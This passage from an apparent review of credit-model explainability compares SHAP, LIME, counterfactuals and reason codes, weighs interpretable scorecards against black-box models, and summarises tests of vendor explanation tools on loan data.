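Always answering "rises" is right 100% of the time when that is the correct answer and 0% of the time when it isn't, while tossing a coin is right 50% of the time in both cases. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination of the two rates.

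The proof uses the fact that SHAP depends on predictions for people very unlike the applicant. Suppose she uses 60% of her card limit and the model's predicted risk rises with card use around that level. One can leave that part of the model unchanged and alter its predictions for people who use 5% or 95% until her card-use contribution takes any chosen value. One can do the same to a model whose predicted risk falls around 60%. The two models then give her card use the same contribution, even though a small increase in it would raise her predicted risk in one model and lower it in the other.

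The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to be altered in this way, which neural networks typically are and linear models are not. Tree models don't strictly meet its assumptions because their predictions change in steps rather than along slopes, but a few small trees could reproduce models A and B exactly.

Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP can also fail outside the worst case, on models that nobody built to defeat it. For a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they showed that the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight public datasets, one of them on credit approvals, and found that SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all their tests. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably.

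A lender can also constrain its model so that the predicted risk never falls as card use rises. The reviewer then knows the direction from the constraint, without needing the attribution. The constraint wouldn't distinguish models A and B, since both already obey it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to check, with over 90% sensitivity, whether any of ten features affects a model whose output doesn't change too abruptly. That search is broad, whereas a reviewer who has found one wrong figure needs only a single run to check its effect.

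### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have led the model to approve it, such as "With card use below 30%, the model would have approved this loan." According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an ideal one describes the smallest possible change. Software searches for the nearest application that the model would approve.

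Counterfactuals show how the two invented models differ. In model A, either lower card use or a longer history would be enough for approval. In model B, both would have to change, so the reviewer learns that correcting the card-use figure alone won't reverse the refusal.

If the software reports only the nearest change for model A, and that change is a longer history, she still wouldn't learn that correcting the card-use figure is also enough. The 2017 paper recommends offering several counterfactuals in many situations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes reasons that are sufficient for a different result from reasons that are necessary, and finds that nearly all existing tools produce a single type of sufficient reason.

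The smallest change that would get an applicant approved depends on how the software compares dollars of income with years in a job. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) explains that the software usually scales each feature by how much it varies in the lender's data. One lender might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the same job while another uses $10,000, so they could give the same applicant different explanations. These scales don't account for which figures are likely to be wrong. If the credit bureau has mixed up two people, the file may contain a collection account and six missed payments that belong to a stranger. Removing them all is a large change on any scale, so a search for the smallest change may never suggest it.

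Barocas and colleagues list other assumptions, mostly about advice to applicants. An applicant may be unable to change one feature without changing others. If she takes a better-paid job, her income rises but her time in the job restarts, and she may still be refused. The advice may conflict with her other plans, or the lender may retrain the model before she has followed it. The explanation also covers only how to get a loan, not how to get one at a rate she would accept.

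The reviewer can ignore some of this, because she is judging today's application with today's model. But she still has to watch for features where a higher value sometimes helps the applicant and sometimes hurts. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. If the explanation lists only "length of employment", she can't tell whether the applicant's time in the job was too short or too long.

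Some tools also leave out changes that an applicant couldn't make. This improves the advice but makes the tool less useful for checking data. For example, such a tool wouldn't suggest removing a missed payment from last year, even though the bureau may have recorded it by mistake. Davis and colleagues built domain constraints into their search and found suggestions for 99% of the people in their test data, which is a good result for a tool that advises applicants. A reviewer would want a version that also considers changes to past records.

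### How attributions become reason codes

US lenders generally have to tell a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, or tell her that she can ask for them. To produce reasons from a black-box model, a lender can choose someone to compare her with, compute how much each feature contributes to the difference between their scores, rank the contributions, and translate the largest into standard phrases. In practice, a notice gives no more than four reasons.

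Barocas and colleagues quote two methods for explaining a denial from the official guidance on Regulation B, the US rule on credit decisions. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Both methods are easy to apply to a scorecard. For black-box models, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes Baseline Shapley, which fills in unrevealed features with the values of one reference applicant and only requires running the model. The two-model example used Baseline Shapley.

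The choice of reference can change the main reason an explanation gives, even when the application and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her card limits. When they compared her with a broad group of people who had narrowly passed, the main reason was the delinquency. When they compared her with people who had passed despite delinquency histories more like hers, and who used 27% of their limits on average, the main reason was her card use. FinRegLab warns that the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of method.

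Both answers are correct for their own comparisons, so the method is still usable if the explanation states the comparison. A reviewer who reads "compared with approved applicants who had also missed payments" can understand why card use comes first. Without that phrase, she may think the model did not account for the missed payments.

Overlapping features can also change how factors rank. Suppose late payments contribute 6 points and card use contributes 4. If two nearly identical features measure late payments, each may get 3 points, and card use then ranks first. Lenders can prevent this by grouping related features before ranking them.

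Translating the explanation into a standard phrase removes still more information. According to Barocas and colleagues, the guidance allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The reviewer would need the recorded value, the direction of its effect and the size of its contribution. The bank has all three when it generates the reason code, so it can show her more than it sends to the applicant.

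A short list of reasons can pass one test of faithfulness to the model and fail another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the sufficiency test, which keeps only the named features and checks whether the prediction holds. The comprehensiveness test removes the named features and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose the bank gives "high card use" as its only reason, and removing a feature means replacing it with the reference applicant's value. In model B, this reason passes the sufficiency test because high card use alone keeps the risk at 20%, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the risk is still 20% without it. In model A, the same reason fails the sufficiency test and passes the comprehensiveness test.

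Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that lenders should justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose. Comprehensiveness is the more useful test for a reviewer checking data, because it measures how the model's output changes when a suspect figure is removed. Shanklin and colleagues also studied a US bank's proposed method of selecting reasons by average Shapley contribution, and found that the purpose of the notices supported some of the bank's choices but did not settle others.

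### When features move together

Income and the share of income that goes on debt payments are usually correlated. If SHAP fills in missing values as though such features were unrelated, the model will have to score impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history. Its predictions for them affect the SHAP chart even though it never learned from anyone like that. Lundberg and Lee's original definition avoids this by averaging over people who share the applicant's known values, and they present the assumption of unrelated features as a simplification. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original definition can give a large contribution to a feature the model doesn't use, because that feature is correlated with one it does use.

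Rankings can also flip when a lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of closely correlated features can simultaneously be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (placing every feature in order). If income and the debt ratio carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next a model that relies more on the debt ratio. The ranking must then change to stay faithful to each model, unless it reports the two features as tied and so gives up completeness.

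The argument is short and looks sound, although the paper is a preprint by independent researchers that misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The argument concerns how features rank across all applicants, so it doesn't establish how often the reasons given to one applicant would change. The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values. The average is a more stable measure of which features matter in the data, but the lender used only one of those models to refuse the applicant, and the average may not describe that model.

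This instability is a bigger problem for a legal notice than for a reviewer's checklist. Applicants get different advice depending on whether the letter cites income or debt. A reviewer would start with the payslip in either case, because both features include income.

### Do explanations have to be verifiable?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. In their example, a program claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, and anyone can check the claim by following the line. The person doesn't need to know how the program found the path, so Fok and Weld consider an explanation's fidelity to the model largely irrelevant to a single decision.

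A chart of feature contributions for a loan application describes how the model reached its prediction but does not show that the prediction is right. A model can make a bad recommendation for reasons that look plausible, or a good one for reasons that look odd. Chance also limits verification. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical applications, one of whom repays while the other defaults, and no explanation could have told them apart.

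Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In only five did people with explanations clearly outperform both the model alone and people alone, and those were the only five whose explanations allowed verification. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published.

Fok and Weld's argument fits unsound rules well, because a reviewer can't verify them from the applicant's file, but it fits wrong data less well. A reviewer can't verify that an applicant will repay, but she can verify that a collection account belongs to the applicant. An explanation that directs her to that account makes this check easier, which Fok and Weld accept can be enough to help. Fidelity matters here, because an explanation that names the wrong feature will send her to the wrong record. They also concede that explanations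 sometimes expose glaring errors, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the claim that an explanation has to be verifiable. Information can improve a decision without confirming or refuting a model's recommendation, if it helps people judge when to rely on their own knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a summary of the model's accuracy. Suppose a bank told its reviewers that the model predicts poorly for people with less than two years of credit history. That wouldn't show whether any particular refusal was correct, but a loan officer who had visited the applicant's café would have good reason to rely more on what she saw there.

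## How much accuracy an interpretable credit model gives up

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest if they predict as well as black boxes. If they don't, a lender that chooses one for its readability will make more bad loans and lose more customers.

### What a point of AUC is worth

Researchers usually use AUC, short for "area under the curve", to measure how well a credit model ranks borrowers by risk. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A difference of 0.01 is one AUC point.

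Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them would default, and the bank approves the 8,000 with the lowest predicted risk. If the scores of good and bad borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width, the bank would approve about 505 defaulters using a model with an AUC of 0.75, about 489 at 0.76, and about 442 at 0.79. If the bank instead kept the default rate on its loans at 6.3%, it could approve about 165 more applicants at 0.76 than at 0.75, and about 580 more at 0.79.

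In this example, a black box that is one point better prevents 16 defaults per 10,000 applications. Reviewers could make up the difference if they replaced 16 more bad approvals with good ones when using the readable model than when using the black box.

The AUC covers the whole range of applicants, so two models with the same AUC may still perform differently near the cut-off. It also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, which a reviewer needs to know when weighing a new fact against the score. Correcting the probabilities may not require a black box. In their East African survey data, Kanziga and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Rescaling the logistic model's probabilities cut this error from 0.158 to 0.088, and adding the black-box correction lowered it only to 0.085.

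### From the 2015 benchmark to recent results

A 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and others, which compared 41 classifiers on several credit datasets, was the standard reference for a decade. According to Kanziga and colleagues, it found that ensemble methods, which combine many models, consistently gained three to five AUC points. By the rough calculation above, a gain of that size is far too large for a lender to ignore.

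In 2018, FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, ran an explainable machine learning challenge. Teams had to make predictions from home-equity credit data and explain them. Rudin's own team won a prize with an additive model that was about as accurate as the black boxes. This shows that an interpretable model can match a black box, but a single contest on one dataset can't establish how often that happens.

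Newer comparisons have mixed results. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) used loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer platform. Kanziga and colleagues used both the survey data on who had a bank account and records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Data | Features | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Boosted trees (black box) |
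|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 87 | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Lending Club | 20 | not given | 0.672 | 0.664 |
| Taiwanese cards | 23 | 0.719 | not tested | 0.775 |
| East African survey | 10 | 0.854 | not tested | 0.873 |

The black box has no advantage on the Lending Club data. The test was realistic in one respect, because Schwartz and colleagues trained the models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. But they didn't tune the boosted trees extensively, so a lender that tuned them more might get a somewhat better score.

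The Taiwanese gap is 5.6 points, possibly because the data list bills, payments and late payments month by month. Boosted trees can learn that two late months in a row are worse than two far apart, while an ordinary logistic regression weighs each month separately. The Lending Club data, by contrast, include a credit score, which already condenses a borrower's history into one number. If this is the reason, developers could recover part of the gap by building better features for the readable model. An explainable boosting machine might also recover some of it, so the gap between logistic regression and boosted trees may overstate how much accuracy a readable model has to give up.

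### When higher accuracy means more bad loans

Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, compared models on 4,445 short-term UK loans with 13 features. Logistic regression made correct predictions for 79.1% of loans, compared with 78.8% for a set of neural networks and 76.7% for boosted trees. The difference between logistic regression and boosted trees was not statistically significant. A short decision tree, which used at most five questions to classify each loan, was correct for 72.6%.

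They then used the neural networks to improve the tree. In plots of the networks' predictions, savings appeared to matter more than home ownership or a fixed job, and the effect of some features appeared to depend on others. For example, a fixed job lowered the predicted risk only if the applicant also had positive savings. People chose which of these findings to build into the tree. The new tree was slightly longer, but a reviewer could still follow it. Its accuracy was 76.6%, almost the same as that of the boosted trees.

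However, the improved tree caught only 41.9% of defaulters, while the original caught 63.5%. Per 1,000 applicants, the improved tree approves about 100 more good borrowers and 63 more bad ones. That is a gain only if a bad loan costs the lender less than 1.6 times what a good loan earns, and a default can cost much more than that. Approving everyone would have been right 71% of the time, because about 71% of the borrowers repaid. Comparing models by percentage correct can therefore favour the wrong one, whether or not it is readable.

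### Cutting a long model to ten features

An explainable boosting machine with 87 features is transparent to its developers, but 87 curves are too many for a loan officer to read. Schwartz and colleagues therefore trained a black-box model (boosted trees) on all the features, ranked the features by SHAP, and trained an explainable boosting machine on only the highest-ranked ones. Using more than ten features barely improved its performance.

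SHAP's weaknesses do less harm when it is used to choose features for a short model than when it is used to explain one refusal. If a poor feature ranks highly, the developers will see the short model perform badly on test data. Correlated features still cause some trouble, so Schwartz and colleagues removed the lower-ranked feature of each closely correlated pair unless it was among the top ten. Removing a top-ten feature often made predictions worse.

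The short model is also less transparent than its length suggests, because its leading inputs include the applicant's FICO score, which is itself the output of a model. A reviewer can see exactly how much the score counted, but if someone else's debt has lowered it, she has to open the credit file to find that debt, because the model's ten curves don't show it.

Schwartz and colleagues also tried adding terms for pairs of features. Nine such terms improved one performance measure by at most 0.4%. The term for income and loan size seemed to assign higher risk to people with high incomes and small loans than to people with low incomes and large loans, which the researchers considered contrary to financial sense. The separate curves for income and loan size looked reasonable. A pair term only corrects the sum of the two separate curves, so it can look absurd by itself even when the total is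 sensible. A loan officer could easily misread it the same way, so leaving the terms out was probably worth the small loss in performance.

Lumadjeng and colleagues seem to have used the same Taiwanese data as Kanziga and colleagues. They cut an equation with 26 features to about 12, which lowered performance only slightly, from 0.380 to 0.377 on a measure where guessing would score 0.221. Keeping only the direction of each feature's effect, and not its size, gave 0.381. But they started from a readable equation and didn't compare it with a black box, so their tests don't show how far the equation itself was behind one.

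### Where black boxes still win

Black-box models have the clearest advantage when a lender has many features or lacks the usual ones. Both can be true with alternative data such as phone records, which supply many weak predictors for people with no borrowing history. Kanziga and colleagues cite earlier work in which features from phone call records predicted repayment of small loans.

Their own evidence on thin credit files is suggestive but weak. Among the survey respondents with the least education, phone access and formal work, the AUC was 0.782 for logistic regression and 0.856 for boosted trees, a gap of 7.4 points, compared with 1.9 points for all respondents. Only 2.4% of this group had a bank account, about 37 people in the test data, so the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap. The black-box part of their model also mostly used facts the logistic model already had, so a more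 flexible interpretable model might have found some of the same patterns.

Adding a black-box correction to a scorecard still trades interpretability for accuracy. On the Taiwanese data, the combined model scored 0.776, as good as boosted trees alone. But the correction supplied more than 30% of the prediction for 65% of cardholders, so a reviewer who read only the scorecard would miss a substantial share of the calculation in most files.

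Better ranking can also save a bank money, apart from any effect on individual files, by lowering the capital it must hold against possible losses. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could reduce this requirement by 12.4% to 17%. A bank that expects a reduction of that size will want strong evidence that its reviewers do better with a scorecard.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

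Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, examine cases where many models are equally accurate. Having many such models makes Rudin hopeful of finding a readable one, but it also means that the reason an applicant is refused may depend on an unjustifiable choice between them.

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) trained 200 neural networks on the same invented data, varying only the random numbers used in training. The best 3% all had accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. At some points these networks gave nearly the same prediction but differed in which change to the inputs would raise it. On three real datasets for insurance and credit risk, the researchers also found that switching between about equally good models could produce inconsistent SHAP-style explanations, and sometimes contradictory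 ones, where a feature might count in an applicant's favour under one model and against her under another.

Readable models have this problem too. In a linear model with independent features, Brunet and colleagues show that the coefficient of a feature can lie anywhere in the range

best estimate ± √( ε / (v + α) )

without making the model's error more than ε worse than the best possible. Here v is the average squared value of the feature, and α is a penalty that developers use to keep coefficients small. Suppose ε is 0.01 and α is negligible. If v is 0.64, the coefficient can move by 0.125 in either direction. If v is 0.04, it can move by 0.5. A best estimate of 0.3 would then be compatible with a coefficient of −0.1, which reverses the feature's effect.

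A low v is typical of a warning sign that few applicants have, such as a rare type of debt. Because it applies to so few people, changing its coefficient barely changes the model's overall accuracy, but it may decide whether they get a loan. Correlation between features widens the range further.

If a reviewer suspects a wrong figure, she needs to know what the bank's actual model does with it, and other equally accurate models are irrelevant. If she suspects an unsound rule, disagreement among those models is useful evidence, and the bank could report it in one line. Suppose ten equally accurate models all count a rare type of debt against the applicant. The rule then has some support in the data, though all ten could share a flaw. If four of them instead count the debt in the applicant's favour, the data don't show which way it should count, and the reviewer has more room to use her own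 judgement.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining several models to make explanations more consistent. As with averaged SHAP values, these explanations account for a refusal only if the bank used the combined model to make that decision. If ten short scorecards use the same bands, the bank can average their points into a single card. Otherwise, the combined model is longer than any one of them.

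### The case against limiting lenders to simple models

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that forcing lenders to use fully transparent models can give worse results than allowing complex ones and checking them with a well-chosen explanation. In their theory, a regulator oversees a lender with different aims. The regulator can understand only a short summary of a model, represented as a linear equation with a few features. It can either require the lender to use a model that short or allow any model whose summary looks acceptable.

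When the two sides want different predictions for the same applicants, allowing the complex model is better for the regulator if

error in summarising (lender's ideal model − regulator's ideal model) < error in summarising (regulator's ideal model)

The error is the average squared amount that the best short summary misses. The rule compares how complicated the disagreement is with how complicated good lending is. Suppose a home-equity credit line is a sign of a safe borrower in good years and a risky one in a recession. The lender cares about the average year and the regulator about recessions, so they disagree about this feature but agree on everything else. The regulator can resolve the disagreement by checking how the model treats that one feature, whereas banning complex models would reduce accuracy everywhere to fix a single coefficient. If the two sides disagreed about hundreds of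 combinations of features, a short summary would miss most of the disagreement, and a simple model could be the better choice.

The explanation has to address the disagreement. A general summary of what drives the score might feature past defaults, because they predict best, and omit home-equity lines.

Blattner and colleagues trained boosted trees on credit bureau data, using over 500 features and more than 200,000 borrowers. With no oversight, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Constraining the model with a general explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and using an explanation aimed at differences between the groups reduced it to nearly zero. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced the gap by only one point and made predictions considerably worse.

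These results are a serious objection to a blanket ban on black boxes. They may overstate the loss from using readable models, since the simple alternative was a linear regression on a few features rather than something like a ten-feature explainable boosting machine. They also concern a regulator that knows what it is worried about, examines the whole model and can reject it before anyone uses it. A loan officer, by contrast, has one file, which may contain any kind of error, and can't change the model.

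When a bank knows about a recurring error, it can also target its explanation to help a reviewer catch that error. If some card issuers don't report credit limits, for example, the bank can show the limit and its source on every file where card use lowered the score. That would probably help the reviewer more than a general chart of the ten most important features. The bank can't target errors it hasn't anticipated, so for those, a model that the reviewer can read from top to bottom has the advantage.

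### Sending disagreements to a person

A lender can also run a scorecard and a black-box model on the same application. If the two results match, the lender follows them. If they differ, the lender sends the file to a reviewer.

Suppose the scorecard is right on 8,800 of 10,000 applications, the black box is right on 8,900, and they disagree on 800. With only two possible decisions, exactly one model is right each time they disagree, so the black box must be right on 450 of those files and the scorecard on 350. Always following the black box would give the right decision on 56% of them, so sending them to a reviewer is worthwhile only if she does better than that. If she gets 65% right, the bank makes 8,970 correct decisions, 70 more than with the black box alone, but someone has to review 800 files.

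If the scorecard rejects an applicant because of one collection account but the black box approves the application, a reviewer can start by checking that account and then look for anything else in the file that might outweigh it. But many disagreements will involve applicants close to both cut-offs, where the models differ only slightly and either decision is reasonable. The bank could save the reviewer time by sending only files where the predicted risks are far apart, such as 4% and 15%.

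In the example, both models are wrong on another 750 applications, and none of these reach the reviewer. Wrong data will often cause such shared errors, because both models use the same credit file, and a stranger's debt on it can make both predictions wrong. A fact that neither model uses won't make them disagree either. The design is better at finding files where the models process the same data differently, but it can miss some of these too, because models can agree on a prediction for contradictory reasons, as Brunet and colleagues found. A bank that used disagreement to choose files for review would still need people to check a sample of the files on which its models agree.

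## Tests of explanation quality on loan data

Researchers can score an explanation without showing it to anyone by checking it against the model it describes. A lender could use these tests to compare explanation tools before giving one to its reviewers.

### How to score an explanation

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Suppose a tool lists four features as the reasons for a refusal. A tester can improve the applicant's values for those features, run the model again and see how far the predicted risk falls. She can also check whether the model refuses other applicants with nearly the same four values. Either result needs a comparison with four features picked at random, because in some models changing almost any feature changes the score.

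Stability is how little an explanation changes when something minor changes. LIME makes randomly altered copies of an application, so two runs can explain the same refusal differently. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices to measure this and tries them on credit-risk data. According to the *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), one index measures whether repeated runs pick the same features, and the other whether they give those features similar weights. SHAP values can also change between training runs of a model, and *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines this using credit card defaults. Kanziga and colleagues resample their test data 500 times and treat an unstable SHAP ranking as a warning about individual explanations. A reviewer who saw that warning would know not to rely much on the order of the features.

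A tester measures agreement by applying two explanation methods to the same model and applicant and counting the reasons they share. Agreement is weak evidence of quality, since two methods can make the same mistake. But if the methods disagree, the record a reviewer checks first depends on which tool her bank bought.

An explanation is useful for changing the outcome if acting on it would turn the refusal into an approval. The tester checks this by changing the features named in the explanation by realistic amounts and counting how many refusals the model reverses.

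### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

In 2022 FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford published tests of explanation tools that vendors were selling to lenders. The updated results are in Blattner and Spiess (2023), *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The researchers used a credit bureau's records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers' models predicted whether an applicant would fall seriously behind on a card, go bankrupt or have a card debt written off within two years.

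Two of the models, a logistic regression (AUC 0.820) and a small neural network (AUC 0.802), used 44 features. The other two, boosted trees (AUC 0.871) and a larger neural network (AUC 0.860), were black boxes that used all 652 features. Some vendors also supplied their own models.

Seven vendors took part in the project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them named reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. Each tool had to name four features behind each of 3,000 refusals, where a refusal meant a predicted risk above 10%. The published results don't show which vendor gave which answers.

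The table shows the average results for four SHAP tools, which picked the features that raised the applicant's risk most, and for three LIME tools.

| Model | Test | SHAP | LIME | Four random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | Similar applicants whom the model would approve | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Black boxes | Change in predicted risk after altering the features | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
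| Black boxes | Refusals that the change reversed | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression | Similar applicants whom the model would approve | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression | Change in predicted risk after altering the features | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
| Logistic regression | Refusals that the change reversed | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The LIME tools did little better than chance on the black-box models. They did much better on the logistic regression, and even beat SHAP when the researchers altered the features. Blattner and Spiess suggest this is because LIME fits a linear model. The open-source tools did about as well as the vendors' products.

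Two further tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP values and ignored whether each feature raised or lowered the risk. For the black-box models, the model would have approved 15% to 24% of the similar applicants found with these tools, compared with at most 6% for the other SHAP tools. Ranking by size alone can list a long credit history as a reason for refusal even though it helped the applicant. A bank can easily fix this, but a reviewer who sees only the list might not notice the error.

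With the better SHAP tools, the black boxes refused 96% of the applicants who were similar to a refused applicant on the four named features, but changing those features reversed only 13% of refusals. Correlated features probably explain much of the difference. Someone who matches an applicant on payments missed in the past six months has probably also missed a similar number over the past year and the past two years, and the model may use all of these figures. Changing one of them leaves the rest unchanged. The lists were therefore more useful to a reviewer for finding the right part of the file than for predicting what correcting one figure would do.

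The 13% figure also depends on the sample. Blattner and Spiess drew the refused applicants at random, and many had predicted risks far above the cut-off. A drop of 4 points would reverse a refusal at a predicted risk of 13% but not at 40%. A correction would probably change the decision more often at banks that send reviewers the cases in a band around the cut-off.

### How far the tools agreed

For the same applicant and black box, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, while two LIME tools shared only 0.3. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for the SHAP tools and 1.1 for the LIME tools.

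Blattner and Spiess conclude that most of the disagreement among the better tools disappears once related features are grouped. Their counts support this only for the broadest grouping. When they sorted the features into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balances and credit limits, the overlap between the SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four. It reached 3.1 when they used four groups based on the type of loan, but with those groups even the LIME tools had an overlap of 2.4. Better evidence for their view is that the features two SHAP tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Many of the mismatches were therefore between related features, and a reviewer might have opened the same record in either case.

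The researchers also applied the same SHAP tools to different models. The two black boxes had similar AUCs, but only 30% of the features identified for the same applicant matched. For the logistic regression and the small neural network, which used the same 44 features, only 7% matched. The models may have used the data differently, so the low overlap isn't necessarily a fault in the tools.

### Reasons for a refusal and routes to approval

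In a second task, the vendors had to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, an average of eight changes per applicant reversed 80% of refusals. For the boosted trees, an average of 62 changes reversed 36%. The most successful tool for the boosted trees reversed 98% but needed 235 changes per applicant, while the least successful reversed 7% with four changes. About a quarter of the changes proposed for the boosted trees were larger than any the researchers had seen in the data over 12 months.

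These routes often overlapped little with the reasons given for refusal. For the boosted trees, a typical vendor's route shared only one feature with the four that the vendor had named as reasons, and for 37% of applicants it shared none. Two vendors' routes for the same applicant had nothing in common in 88% of cases.

The same project found that knowing which features cause a problem doesn't always help to fix it. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a workshop paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report that dropping the features that contributed most to gaps between demographic groups, as vendors advised, made the models less accurate and not significantly fairer. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better, probably because they could adjust many features at once.

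The study describes tools as they were in 2022, and the vendors may have changed them since. The models were also less refined than a working lender's, and the credit bureau hid some feature names, so the researchers couldn't test the step from features to reason codes. They also didn't know the true reasons for any refusal, so they could show that one list of reasons was better than another, but not that the better list was correct.

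### Invented loan data with known answers

Researchers can avoid that last problem by simulating borrowers. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, created 250 datasets, each with 50,000 to 150,000 borrowers, of whom 3% to 7% defaulted. For each feature, they set how much the values for defaulters and non-defaulters overlapped, then added noise, outliers and missing values. Features with less overlap, less noise, fewer outliers and fewer missing values stood higher in the true ranking.

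The researchers trained boosted trees and neural networks on the data and compared the true ranking of features with the rankings from two explanation methods, SHAP and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values among borrowers and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. SHAP came closer to the true ranking, especially for boosted trees, but the accuracy of both methods could vary considerably with the dataset and the model.

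The true ranking describes the data, however, and a model may not use the data fully. If a neural network fails to learn from an informative feature, an accurate explanation of that network will rank the feature low and score badly on this test. Alonso and Carbó partly guard against this by tuning their models carefully. They acknowledge that their features are almost unrelated to one another. Real credit features overlap heavily, which causes SHAP more trouble. The test evaluates rankings across all borrowers, so it is more relevant to a developer checking a model than to a reviewer with one file.

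### When defaults are rare

A lender may have data on very few defaults by an unusual type of borrower. Suppose 2% of borrowers default and a lender's data include 100 people with a rare kind of debt. If the debt doesn't affect risk, the lender should expect two defaults among them. But in about one sample in seven, chance alone will produce four or more, making the group look at least twice as risky as everyone else. In a similar share of samples, none will default. Models trained on different samples may therefore treat the debt in opposite ways, and even a perfect explanation method would then give opposite reasons.

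LIME adds its own instability. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes an index of explanation stability and calculates it for several models without first balancing the numbers of good and bad outcomes in the data. On German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans, LIME explanations scored 0.79 for a random forest (a set of decision trees trained separately) but only 0.65 and 0.64 for two kinds of boosted trees. SHAP explanations generally scored higher. The choice of model can therefore affect the stability of explanations as well as the accuracy of predictions.

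But about 30% of the loans in German Credit are bad, so the result is weak evidence about a lender with a default rate of 2%. Alonso and Carbó's default rates of 3% to 7% are more realistic, but the range is too narrow to show whether explanations get worse as defaults become rarer. A lender can check this on its own records by retraining the model on different samples and comparing the reasons the lender would give the same applicants.

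### Whether the named features can change the decision

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure how often an applicant could reverse a refusal by changing a single feature. They define the responsiveness of feature j for applicant x as

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Here f is the model, and Aⱼ(x) is the set of possible changes to feature j, together with any resulting changes to other features. The score is the share of those changes that lead to approval. In one of the paper's examples, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. It would approve her with a guarantor however many loans she had, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

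The tests covered explanations of up to four features on three public loan datasets. The table gives the results for boosted trees as a share of refused applicants.

| Data | One change is enough | Several changes are needed | No possible change works | SHAP named a feature that works | LIME named a feature that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
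| German Credit | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

On the home-equity data, 82% of SHAP explanations included no feature that could reverse the decision by itself, partly because no such feature existed for three-quarters of the applicants. Among applicants who had one, SHAP identified at least one in 70% of cases. That rate was 75% on Give Me Some Credit but only about 1% on German Credit, where applicants can change just nine of the 36 features. Restricting SHAP to those nine raised the share of all German Credit refusals for which it identified such a feature from 0.9% to 32.7%, still less than half the maximum possible.

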